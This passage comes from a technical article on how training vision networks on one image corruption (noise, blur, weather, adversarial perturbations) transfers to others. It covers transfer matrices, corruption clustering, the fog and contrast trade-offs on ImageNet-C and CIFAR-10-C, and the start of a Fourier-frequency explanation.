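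The strength of the noise probably matters as well. ImageNet-C's impulse noise replaces at most 27% of the colour values. Half of the salt-and-pepper levels that Geirhos and colleagues used for training replaced at least 50% of the pixels, and the highest replaced 95%. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C also pushes many values to 0 or 1, so training on it exposes a network to some of the isolated extreme values found in impulse noise.

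The uniform-noise images were also harder because Geirhos and colleagues always converted the photograph to grey and cut its contrast to 30% before adding the noise. The networks trained on all but one distortion had seen grey pictures and low-contrast pictures, but apart from built-in combinations like this one, they had seen only one manipulation at a time. Those that had not trained on uniform noise may never have learned to handle a picture that was both low-contrast and noisy.

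Finally, the two groups measured different things. Geirhos and colleagues compared accuracy at a single intermediate level of each distortion. If training on salt-and-pepper noise had helped a little with weak uniform noise, they might have missed it, because the network would still have been at chance at the level they tested.

None of these experiments varied one factor at a time, so we can't tell which difference matters most. Robustness seems to transfer well among the noises in ImageNet-C, but not necessarily to noise with different statistics or to noise on different images.

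### Blur

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took VGG-16, a network already trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, and trained it for three more epochs on various mixtures of sharp and blurred images. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Mild defocus means a blur radius of 4 pixels, and strong defocus means 8 pixels.

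| Test images | No extra training | Sharp and mild defocus | Sharp and strong defocus | Strong defocus only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.4% | 91.0% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Mild defocus | 81.5% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| Strong defocus | 61.0% | 66.9% | 87.9% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 73.2% | 79.6% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

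Camera shake and defocus clearly help each other, though not equally. Training on camera shake (with some sharp images) raises accuracy on strong defocus by 21 points, out of the 27 that training on strong defocus achieves. In the other direction, the gain is 11 points out of 20. Putting these results into the formula of Laugros and colleagues gives fractions of 0.81 and 0.52 and a score of about 0.66, very close to the invented example. (This is only an approximation of their method, because the networks started out trained and the share of sharp images varied.)

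Training on camera shake improves accuracy on horizontal motion blur, but training on sharp and defocused images lowers it by two to three points. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that this is because defocus removes fine detail in every direction, whereas horizontal motion removes it in only one. Their camera-shake training used 10,000 different irregular paths, which probably made the network more versatile.

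This explains how Laugros and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues could cite the same experiment for opposite claims, since the table contains both results.

The table also shows that a corruption's strength can matter more than its type. Training on mild defocus raises accuracy on strong defocus by only 6 points, less than a third of the gain from training on severe camera shake.

In the column for strong defocus only, the extra training included no sharp images, and the network's accuracy fell from 91% to 16% on sharp images and from 83% to 28% on horizontal motion. Yet its robustness ratio on horizontal motion, which is accuracy on that corruption divided by clean accuracy, would rise from 0.92 to 1.74. The network would look far more robust even though it had become much less accurate on both kinds of image. Laugros and colleagues largely avoid this problem by leaving half of each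 training batch clean.

Some of the transfer occurs between groups. In the matrix of Laugros and colleagues, the blurs, the noises, pixelate and JPEG compression all overlap significantly, and the researchers point out that all of these damage an image's texture. This fits the finding by Parde and colleagues that blur training also helped with noise.

### Weather and digital

It's harder to say whether training on one weather or digital corruption improves robustness to the others. Three teams have trained networks on some of these corruptions and tested them on others, and they describe their results quite differently.

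Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, compared the networks' weights as well as their accuracy. They began with one set of weights, $\theta_{\text{init}}$, and trained a standard network $\theta_{\text{std}}$ on clean images and a robust network $\theta_c$ on images with corruption $c$. The changes made by the two kinds of training are

$$v_{\text{base}}=\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta_{\text{init}},\qquad v_c=\theta_c-\theta_{\text{init}}.$$

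Both changes include whatever the network learned about recognising the objects in the dataset. To remove that shared part, they take the projection $P_{v_{\text{base}}}(v_c)$, the part of $v_c$ that lies in the direction of $v_{\text{base}}$, and subtract it:

$$\mathrm{RWS}_c=v_c-P_{v_{\text{base}}}(v_c).$$

The remainder is the corruption's robust weight signature, which ideally contains only what the network learned about handling that corruption. This assumes that knowledge of the dataset and knowledge of the corruption are almost independent in the weights, an assumption Cai and colleagues themselves call "somewhat gross". The method also needed to start from a network trained on ImageNet or on the clean dataset. When they started from random weights, the standard and robust networks ended up too far apart to compare usefully.

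If two corruptions require similar changes to a network, their signatures should point in similar directions. Cai and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. They used VGG-16 on TinyImageNet, with every corruption at severity 5. They also made a transfer matrix from the same networks, recording how much accuracy each network gained or lost on the other corruptions.

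Cai and colleagues report that both matrices follow the four groups of Hendrycks and Dietterich. Training on one corruption tends to help with similar ones and may even reduce robustness to corruptions from other groups. By their account, the weather corruptions help one another, as do the digital ones. But they base this claim on the overall pattern in the two charts and do not report average transfer within and between groups, so it is difficult to judge how closely the pattern follows the groups.

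Signatures for the same corruption have a similarity above 0.5 between CIFAR-10 and its 100-category version, CIFAR-100, and above 0.3 between CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Signatures for different corruptions mostly have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. So a signature captures something specific to its corruption and not only to the dataset.

The same comparison also suggests that the groups are less clear-cut. Frost, three blurs and JPEG compression are consistently among the corruptions most similar to the rest. Impulse noise is consistently among the least similar, which fits the idea that replacing pixel values is a different problem from adding noise to them. The order varies somewhat with the datasets compared. Gaussian noise ranks high in comparisons between the CIFAR datasets and low in the comparison with TinyImageNet, while contrast does the reverse.

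*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) repaired trained networks for one corruption at a time. It used class activation maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The method first adjusts the network so that its map for a corrupted image matches the original network's map for the clean image, then trains it to classify both clean and corrupted images. *AR2* repeated these steps several times with corruptions at severity 3 and tested the repaired networks on all five severities.

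On ImageNet-C, robustness held steady or improved in 138 of the 210 off-target pairs (65.7%). In the other 72, corruption error rose by an average of 0.84%. On CIFAR-10-C, robustness fell in only 7 of the 210 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues report many reductions in corruption error of more than 20%.

Six of those seven losses came from networks repaired for contrast, and one came from the network repaired for fog. This limits how many of the losses could have occurred within a group. Each group of four corruptions has twelve off-target pairs, since each of its four networks faces three other corruptions. Performance worsened on at most one of the twelve pairs in the weather group and at most three in the digital group. Fog and contrast, whose programs are so similar, were the only two sources of harm, and they are also the two corruptions on which noise training made networks worse.

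But some of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C may have come from the repaired networks becoming better classifiers in general, rather than from transfer between corruptions. The original network had a clean error of 8.6%, and the fifteen repaired networks had clean errors between 6.1% and 7.5%. That general improvement would lower their error on most corruptions, whatever they trained on. On ImageNet, where 14 of the 15 repaired networks were slightly worse on clean images than the original, losses were ten times as common. A fairer test would compare each repaired network with one that had received the same extra training on clean images.

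The third study, in an appendix to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found the least transfer. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on one or several ImageNet-C corruptions, with a random severity for each image. They concluded that, with some exceptions, the networks were robust only to the corruptions they had been trained on.

### Why the matrices disagree

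The disagreement is partly about what counts as transfer. Zhang and colleagues count every off-target pair that did not get worse, while the appendix's standard is whether a network became robust to corruptions outside its training. A one-point gain on every off-target pair would be a perfect result by the first standard and a failure by the second. When transfer is positive, the overlapping score is more informative than either, because it measures the gain relative to what direct training would have achieved.

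The experiments also differ in almost everything else.

| Study | How the networks learned | Strength in training | Networks | Reported transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | from scratch, 100 epochs for one distortion | random, up to extreme | ResNet-50, 16 categories | near chance from one noise to another |
| *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* | 120 epochs | random severity | ResNet-50 | little, with exceptions |
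| Laugros and colleagues | from scratch, 40 epochs, half the images clean | ImageNet-C corruptions | ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 | strong among noises, significant among texture-damaging corruptions |
| Vasiljevic and colleagues | already trained, three more epochs | fixed defocus radii, varied camera shake | VGG-16 | strong between defocus and camera shake |
| Cai and colleagues | already trained on ImageNet | severity 5 | VGG-16 on TinyImageNet | follows the four groups |
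| Zhang and colleagues | already trained, then repaired | severity 3 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 138 of 210 pairs kept or improved |

Architecture is unlikely to be the main cause. The two studies with the least transfer used ResNet-50, but so did Zhang and colleagues, and Laugros and colleagues got similar matrices from two architectures.

The training procedure is a more likely explanation for the differences in transfer. Studies that started from a trained network, or mixed many clean images into the training, generally found more transfer. A network trained from scratch on one corruption may come to depend on whatever that corruption leaves intact. A network that already recognises objects and continues to train on clean images is less likely to lose features that are useful elsewhere. A VGG-16 that began as a good general classifier still lost most of its accuracy on sharp images and on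 horizontal motion blur after further training on strong defocus alone, which suggests that starting from a trained network is not enough without clean images.

The strength of the training corruption also matters, though less predictably. Parde and colleagues found that networks trained on milder noise were much less robust than those trained on strong noise. Their networks trained on snow, fog and rain also made weaker gains, which they attribute to the weather images being less severely degraded. Claims that training on weather corruptions helps little therefore call for caution, because the weak gains may come from the corruptions' strength rather than their type.

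The appendix includes tests on both the released ImageNet-C images and images corrupted in memory. The compression in the released files may hide some of the benefit of training, as with Inception v3.

No study has varied the starting point, the share of clean images and the corruption strength separately across a full transfer matrix. Until one does, a transfer matrix is best read as a description of one training procedure. The relative pattern, such as training on one noise improving robustness to other noises, is more likely than the size of any entry to hold under other procedures.

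### Six clusters from forty corruptions

If the four groups are only partly right, corruptions can instead be grouped by how they measure against each other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) did this for 40 corruptions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, again using ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100. They calculated the overlapping score for every pair, which gave each corruption a list of 40 scores. They then grouped corruptions with similar lists using K-means, a standard algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of clusters.

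The number of clusters was a judgement. More clusters make the members of each one more alike, but also separate corruptions that are still quite similar. Laugros and colleagues increased the number until the average correlation between lists within a cluster passed 0.5, which happened at six. They name five of the clusters:

- spatial transformations
- blurs
- variations in lighting
- fine-grain artefacts
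- colour distortions

The remaining cluster is a mixture of corruptions that overlap much less with one another. Laugros and colleagues expect that it would split if they added more corruptions.

Of the ImageNet-C groups, only blur is still recognisable in the clusters. The noises cluster with the fine-grain artefacts. Changes in brightness and contrast, which ImageNet-C splits between weather and digital, share the lighting cluster, as the programs that generate them would suggest. The lack of a weather or digital cluster is the clearest evidence that these two groups describe where a corruption comes from rather than how networks respond to it.

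To check the clusters, Laugros and colleagues tested 21 existing models on ImageNet photographs with each of the 40 corruptions. Fifteen had some feature that might affect robustness, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or much more training data, and six were ordinary versions of the same architectures. They measured how much each corruption lowered each model's accuracy and then, for each pair of corruptions, calculated the correlation between the two sets of 21 drops. A correlation of 1 would mean that exactly the same models cope well with both corruptions.

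The average correlation was 0.67 between corruptions in the same cluster and 0.10 between corruptions in different clusters. This is good evidence because it does not depend on the networks used to build the clusters, and the 21 models became robust in many different ways. The correlations show whether robustness to two corruptions occurs together in existing models, whatever produced it, which is slightly different from what the transfer matrix measures.

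Corruptions in different clusters may still interact, because an average of 0.10 could combine some clearly positive correlations with some negative ones. For example, the blurs and the fine-grain artefacts are separate clusters here, although Laugros and colleagues had found significant overlap between blurs and noises in ImageNet-C. The clustering also uses scores cut off at zero, so a corruption that harms another and one that has no effect on it both score 0, and the algorithm cannot use the difference to separate them.

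Laugros and colleagues then used the clusters to choose corruptions that better predict robustness to natural distribution shifts. The clusters also help readers interpret existing benchmarks.

### What ImageNet-C counts too often and what it leaves out

A benchmark with many overlapping corruptions rewards the same improvement several times. Laugros and colleagues averaged each ImageNet-C corruption's overlap with the others and found that eight contribute the most: the three noises, the four blurs and pixelate. They then compared a standard ResNet-50 with four versions trained by methods known to improve scores on ImageNet-C:

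- SIN+IN adds copies of the training photographs repainted in the style of artworks.
- AugMix blends several random alterations of each image.
- ANT trains against noise designed to mislead the classifier.
- DeepAugment passes images through a neural network with disturbed weights.

The table gives average corruption error, for which lower is better. Border and obstruction are two extra corruptions that are not in ImageNet-C.

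| | Noise, blur and pixelate | Other seven in ImageNet-C | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment improves results by 22 points on noise, blur and pixelate but by only 10 on the other seven corruptions. ANT improves them by 21 and 5. ANT has a better overall mCE than AugMix (about 64 against 66, calculated from the table), but AugMix does better on the other seven corruptions. The mCE would therefore mislead anyone choosing between the two for a camera that has to work in fog and changing light.

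Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains directly to the benchmark's imbalance, because the developers of AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment used ImageNet-C as a reference. This is plausible but not proven. SIN+IN, which they do not include among the methods designed for common corruptions, has the same pattern, with gains of 10 and 5. Noise and blur may be easier to improve on, perhaps because the standard network makes more errors on them.

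To look for gaps in ImageNet-C, Laugros and colleagues tried further corruptions, including shearing and simulated rain. Two of them, border and obstruction, had an overlapping score of zero with all fifteen corruptions in the benchmark. Border fills a band 10 to 45 pixels thick around the edge of the picture with a single random value. Obstruction does the same to a randomly placed square, 50 to 120 pixels on each side. On an image 224 pixels across, the largest square hides almost 29% of the picture. Both corruptions leave the rest of the image unchanged, so a network has to recognise the subject from that part.

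Of the five networks, DeepAugment scores best on ImageNet-C but worst on border and obstruction, where it is 7 and 9 points worse than the standard network. SIN+IN and ANT also do worse than the standard network on both, while AugMix gains slightly on border and is unchanged on obstruction. The losses go beyond what a score of zero had suggested, which was only that robustness to ImageNet-C would not help with these two corruptions.

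## When training on noise or adversarial examples makes other corruptions worse

Training on noise can lower accuracy on some of the benchmark's corruptions, especially fog and contrast. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reported this in 2019 for both Gaussian data augmentation and adversarial training. The size of the loss depends on the noise, the test images and the network used for comparison. Part of the loss comes from lower accuracy on all images, including clean ones.

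### Losses on fog and contrast

The researchers compared several copies of a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with wider layers, on CIFAR-10-C. One was trained normally, and another was an adversarially trained network released by Madry and colleagues. The researchers trained further copies with Gaussian noise, and the one in the table was trained on noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. The table shows accuracy in percent.

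| Severity | Contrast, normal | Contrast, adversarial | Contrast, noise | Fog, normal | Fog, adversarial | Fog, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 94.2 | 84.6 | 77.1 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 63.7 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 76.4 | 43.7 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 64.1 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |

The adversarially trained network is about 8 points behind the normal one on both corruptions at severity 1, and more than 30 points behind at severity 5. The noise-trained network does better than the adversarially trained one at severity 1 but worse at severity 5, where its accuracy on contrast is 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. Training with stronger noise lowers accuracy on contrast more. Averaged over the five severities, it is 92% for the normal network, 59% after training with noise up to 0.1,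 and 42% with noise up to 0.4.

Both methods still raised average accuracy on the whole benchmark, from 76% to about 81% (with the milder noise). Accuracy on shot noise rose from 59% to 92% with noise training and to 83% with adversarial training. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on three of the five blurs. Noise training raised accuracy on glass blur from 51% to 80% but lowered it on the other four blurs by 1 to 10 points.

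Yin and colleagues illustrate the harm from adversarial training with contrast corruption at severity 5, the most severe level, where accuracy falls from 85.66% to 55.29%. Those figures are correct, but average accuracy over all severities falls less, from 92% to 77%, and in their own table it falls only from 82% to 77%.

The difference comes from the normal network. The adversarially trained network has the same scores in both papers on every corruption, apart from rounding, so it is almost certainly the same network. The two normal networks have the same architecture and similar clean accuracy (about 95% and 96%) but differ by ten points on contrast. Adversarial training therefore appears to reduce accuracy on contrast by either 15 points or only 5, depending on which normal network is the baseline. The fog result is more reliable because the loss is 17 or 18 points with either baseline.

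### Why the two methods have similar gains

Noise training and adversarial training both help with noise, and there is a geometric reason for this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes an error with probability $\mu$, where $\mu$ is below one half, then the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

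$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23, while a typical noisy image is about $\sigma\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.5$ from the clean image. So even a small error rate in noise implies an error very close to the clean image. Adversarial training aims to push the nearest error further away, and this requires fewer errors in noise.

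Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* found that most test images came close to the formula's prediction. The argument applies only to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, so it gives no reason to expect a gain or a loss on fog.

### Gains and losses within the same group

The table shows Yin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C as percent accuracy, averaged over the five severities. Their set of corruptions includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.

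| | Normal | Gaussian noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Noise: speckle | 70.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |
| Noise: shot | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Noise: impulse | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 |
| Blur: defocus | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| Blur: Gaussian | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Blur: glass | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Blur: motion | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| Blur: zoom | 80.5 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
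| Weather: snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | 82.6 |
| Weather: fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Weather: brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| Digital: contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
| Digital: elastic | 86.0 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| Digital: pixelate | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 |
| Digital: JPEG | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 |

Training on Gaussian noise raises the group average from 64% to 89% for noise and from 75% to 80% for blur, but lowers it from 90% to 84% for weather. The digital average stays at 80%. From these averages alone, one might conclude that noise training harms robustness to weather and has no effect on digital corruptions.

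The losses do not follow the group boundaries. In the digital group, contrast falls by 25 points, while pixelate rises by 17 and JPEG compression by 11. In the weather group, fog accounts for almost all of the loss, and snow improves. In the blur group, glass blur gains 24 points and motion blur loses 4. Noise is the only group whose members all move in the same direction by similar amounts.

The pattern is similar for adversarial training, but the gains on noise are smaller. The group averages rise from 64% to 78% for noise, from 75% to 82% for blur and from 80% to 82% for digital corruptions, but fall from 90% to 81% for weather. Here too, the digital average rises even though contrast and elastic transform get worse.

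Noise training raises average accuracy over all fifteen corruptions from 77% to 83%, with gains on nine and losses on six. Over the twelve corruptions that aren't noise, the average rises only from 80.6% to 81.4%, because the losses cancel most of the gains.

Yin and colleagues found the same thing on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and twelve corruptions applied in memory. Training with noise up to 0.4 raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 45% to 70%, but lowered it from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on contrast. Accuracy also fell 3 points on brightness and hardly changed on zoom blur. It rose on the other seven corruptions, so noise training harmed accuracy on fewer corruptions than it did on CIFAR-10-C.

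### How compression hides the losses

Most of the harm disappears on the stored, compressed ImageNet-C files. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compared the two versions of fog and contrast on Inception v3. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

| | Normal training, in memory | Noise training, in memory | Normal training, stored files | Noise training, stored files |
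|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 59.9 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

Noise training lowers performance by about 6 points on each corruption when the corruptions are applied in memory, but barely lowers it on the stored files. There, the noise-trained network does slightly better at the mildest severities and slightly worse at the highest.

Two opposite effects probably cancel out. Noise training makes the network worse on fog but better on JPEG compression, where its accuracy rose from 56% to 64% in the in-memory test. Compressing the foggy images lowers the normal network's accuracy by more than 7 points and the noise-trained network's by less than 2. The stored files may be closer to everyday use, since most photographs are JPEGs, but testing on them hides how noise training affects accuracy on fog alone.

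### Better-tuned noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) argued in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that earlier researchers had underestimated noise training because they had not tuned it. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training with noise added to half of each batch. They kept the standard deviation of the noise fixed during training and tried several values, of which about 0.5 worked best. By contrast, the Inception v3 experiment had trained a network from scratch, with noise on every image and a standard deviation drawn at random between zero and 0.4.

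Training on tuned noise raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding the three noise corruptions, the average still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the training also helped substantially with other kinds of corruption. Rusak and colleagues also developed adversarial noise training (ANT), in which a small second network learns to generate noise that misleads the classifier. The basic version generates noise independently for each pixel, while another allows correlation within three-by-three pixel blocks, which makes the noise look more like snow. The table gives accuracy in percent.

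| Training | All fifteen | Snow | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39 | 33 | 46 | 39 |
| Speckle noise | 46 | 34 | 46 | 41 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 49 | 35 | 44 | 39 |
| ANT, independent pixels | 51 | 36 | 44 | 43 |
| ANT, three-by-three blocks | 50 | 39 | 44 | 41 |

Here, accuracy falls by at most 2 points on fog and not at all on contrast. But Rusak and colleagues tested on the stored files, where training Inception v3 on noise without tuning had also caused almost no loss. Their results therefore don't show that tuning removed the trade-off.

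They also applied their method to Inception v3, which allows a closer comparison. On the stored files, their noise training raised accuracy from 42.2% to 43.6% on fog and from 41.0% to 43.3% on contrast, whereas the untuned version had left both almost unchanged. This suggests that tuning adds about 1.5 points on fog and 2.5 on contrast. If it added as much on images corrupted in memory, losses of around 4 points would remain. This estimate is rough because the two normally trained Inception v3 networks differ by 10 points on fog.

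Noise training can also improve accuracy on fog. Rusak and colleagues found that it raised fog accuracy from 50% to 91% on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits. Digits are unusual, though, because a network can recognise them after reducing each pixel to light or dark, which would not work for most photographs.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, help explain why the clean half of each batch matters. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that all had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its loss was lowest on test images with nearly that much noise, and higher on images with more or less. They call this adaptation to one strength of noise σ-overfitting.

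This can happen because nearly all Gaussian noise of a given strength has about the same length, $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, in a space with $n$ dimensions. The noisy copies of an image therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere around it, and training only on them does not guarantee good performance inside the sphere, where the clean image is. Including clean images in each batch reduces the problem. Using the best noise strength for each scheme, Kireev and colleagues got 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when every training image was noisy and 85.0% when half were. On ImageNet-100, the figures were 46.7% and 55.2%, compared with 47.5% for normal training.

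σ-overfitting is unlikely to be the main cause of the losses on fog and contrast. The noise-trained networks in the two 2019 papers saw a range of strengths down to zero, and they still did much worse on both corruptions.

### Smaller adversarial changes

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on corrupted images far more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another team. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 29%, against 39% for a normal ResNet-50. Accuracy fell from 46% to 6% on fog and from 39% to 8% on contrast. It also fell on the noise corruptions, which did not happen on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy improved by 3 to 9 points on pixelate, JPEG compression and glass blur. A larger adversarially trained network did almost as badly on fog and contrast.

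They also tested an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that mislead a network when added to almost any image. Its average accuracy was slightly higher than a normal AlexNet's, at 22.2% against 21.1%, but its accuracy was much lower on fog (4% against 18%) and contrast (5% against 15%).

Kireev and colleagues object that researchers had judged adversarial training by published networks, without adjusting the size of the adversarial changes. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different limits on that size. With a common limit of 8/255 per colour value, or eight steps on the usual 256-step scale, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.5% of normal training. With a limit of 1/255, it was 82.7%.

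Limiting the overall length of the change, instead of the change to each colour value, worked slightly better still. It reached 83.4% and raised the averages of all four groups. Gaussian noise training lowered the weather and digital averages, even at the best noise strength.

But accuracy on fog and contrast fell with every method in that comparison, including adversarial training with the best budget. The weather and digital averages rose only because the other corruptions in each group improved by more. CIFAR-10-C has no added compression, so these results are better evidence than those from ImageNet-C that tuning does not fully remove the trade-off. Tuning does make adversarial training much better on average, at least on small images, but on ImageNet-100 the best version raised average accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

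### A trade-off or a general loss of accuracy

A network that becomes less accurate on clean images will usually become less accurate on mildly corrupted ones too. If its accuracy falls by about as much on fog as on clean images, it has become a worse classifier in general. There is a trade-off between corruptions only if accuracy on fog falls by more than the drop on clean images can explain.

The adversarially trained Wide ResNet, for example, has a clean accuracy of about 87%, some 8 points below the normally trained network. At severity 1 it is also about 8 points behind on fog and contrast, so the general loss of accuracy can explain the whole gap. But that loss can't fully explain the gaps of more than 30 points at severity 5.

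The next table compares the change in clean accuracy with the changes on fog and contrast, in percentage points. Both normal networks serve as baselines for the adversarially trained Wide ResNet.

| Study | Training and test images | Clean | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | noise, CIFAR-10-C | −2.6 | −18.0 | −25.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | adversarial, CIFAR-10-C | −9.0 | −17.3 | −5.3 |
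| *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* | adversarial, CIFAR-10-C | about −8 | −17.7 | −15.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | noise, ImageNet in memory | −2.0 | −9.8 | −8.7 |
| *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* | noise, ImageNet in memory | −1.7 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| Rusak and colleagues | tuned noise on ResNet-50, stored files | −0.2 | about −2 | about 0 |
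| Rusak and colleagues | adversarial on ResNet-50, stored files | about −15 | −40.0 | −31.3 |

Untuned noise training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast several times as much as on clean images, so the trade-off is real. In the CIFAR-10-C results of Yin and colleagues, motion blur is the only other corruption that loses more accuracy than clean images, and the difference is only one point. Brightness, elastic transform and defocus blur lose between 1 and 2.5 points, which is no more than clean images lose.

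Adversarial training is harder to judge because the result depends on the baseline. With the baseline of Yin and colleagues, fog is the only corruption on which accuracy falls more than it does on clean images. Accuracy falls by 5 points on low-contrast images and by 9 on clean ones, so the network keeps 88% of its clean accuracy under low contrast, compared with 85% for the normal network. With the other baseline, accuracy falls nearly twice as much on low-contrast images as on clean ones. The 8-point loss on brightness contributes heavily to the method's poor mCE, but it is smaller than the clean loss, so it is not evidence of a trade-off between corruptions.

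How much clean accuracy falls also depends on the method. In the ImageNet-100 experiments of Kireev and colleagues, training from scratch with noise added to half of the images lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%, whereas Rusak and colleagues lost almost none when they trained an existing network further with noise. Kireev and colleagues also tested AdvProp, a form of adversarial training that uses separate normalisation layers for clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 95.1% for normal training, and it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 82.9%, so a network can become more robust on average with very little loss on clean images.

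## The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues proposed that spatial frequency explains why training on noise improves accuracy on some corruptions, such as glass blur, and reduces it on others, such as fog and contrast. On their account, noise training helps when a corruption damages fine detail and hurts when it disturbs gradual variation across the image. To test this, they needed to measure how much of a corruption lies at each frequency, which is normally done with the Fourier transform.

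### Splitting an image into waves

A grey image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high is a grid of 1,024 numbers. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites those numbers as a sum of waves, each of which looks like evenly spaced light and dark stripes with soft edges. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, write each wave out as a cosine. For an image $d$ pixels wide and high, a wave with $i$ cycles across the image and $j$ cycles down it has the value

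$$A\cos\left(2\pi\,\frac{ix+jy}{d}-\phi\right)$$

at the pixel in column $x$ and row $y$. $A$ is the strength of the wave and $\phi$ determines where the stripes fall. The wave (0, 0) has no stripes, so it is simply the average brightness of the image. The wave (1, 0) brightens and darkens once from left to right. The wave (16, 0) alternates from each pixel to the next, which is the fastest change that 32 pixels can hold. If neither $i$ nor $j$ is zero, the stripes run diagonally.

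The transform finds the strength and position of every wave in an image $X$:

$$\mathcal{F}(X)[i,j]=\sum_{x,y}X[x,y]\;e^{-2\pi\sqrt{-1}\,(ix+jy)/d}.$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. The formula multiplies the image by the wave, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results, so the total is large when the light parts of the image line up with the wave's light stripes. Each total is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives the position of the stripes.

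For example, a row of four pixels with the values 1, 0, 1, 0 has the transform 2, 0, 2, 0. The first 2 is the sum of the pixels, so their average is 0.5. The other 2 represents the fastest wave, which alternates between +0.5 and −0.5. Adding this wave to the average gives back 1, 0, 1, 0. An inverse transform rebuilds any image in the same way, so the waves contain the same information as the pixels.

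The squared pixel values of an image add up to the same total as the squared magnitudes of its waves, apart from a constant factor. Researchers call this total the energy, so they can calculate what share of the energy lies in any set of frequencies. They transform the red, green and blue values separately and usually draw the result as a square chart with the lowest frequency at the centre. All but a few waves fill two cells, one on either side of the centre, because stripes look the same from both directions.

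A filter sets some waves to zero and then applies the inverse transform. The low-pass filter of Yin and colleagues keeps a square of a given width around the lowest frequency, so the picture looks blurred. Their high-pass filter rearranges the chart so that the highest frequency is at the centre, then keeps a square around it. On a 32-pixel image, a high-pass filter of width 27 keeps only waves with at least three cycles in both directions. If this definition is taken literally, the filter also deletes very fine vertical stripes, because they do not vary from top to bottom.

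### The argument in steps

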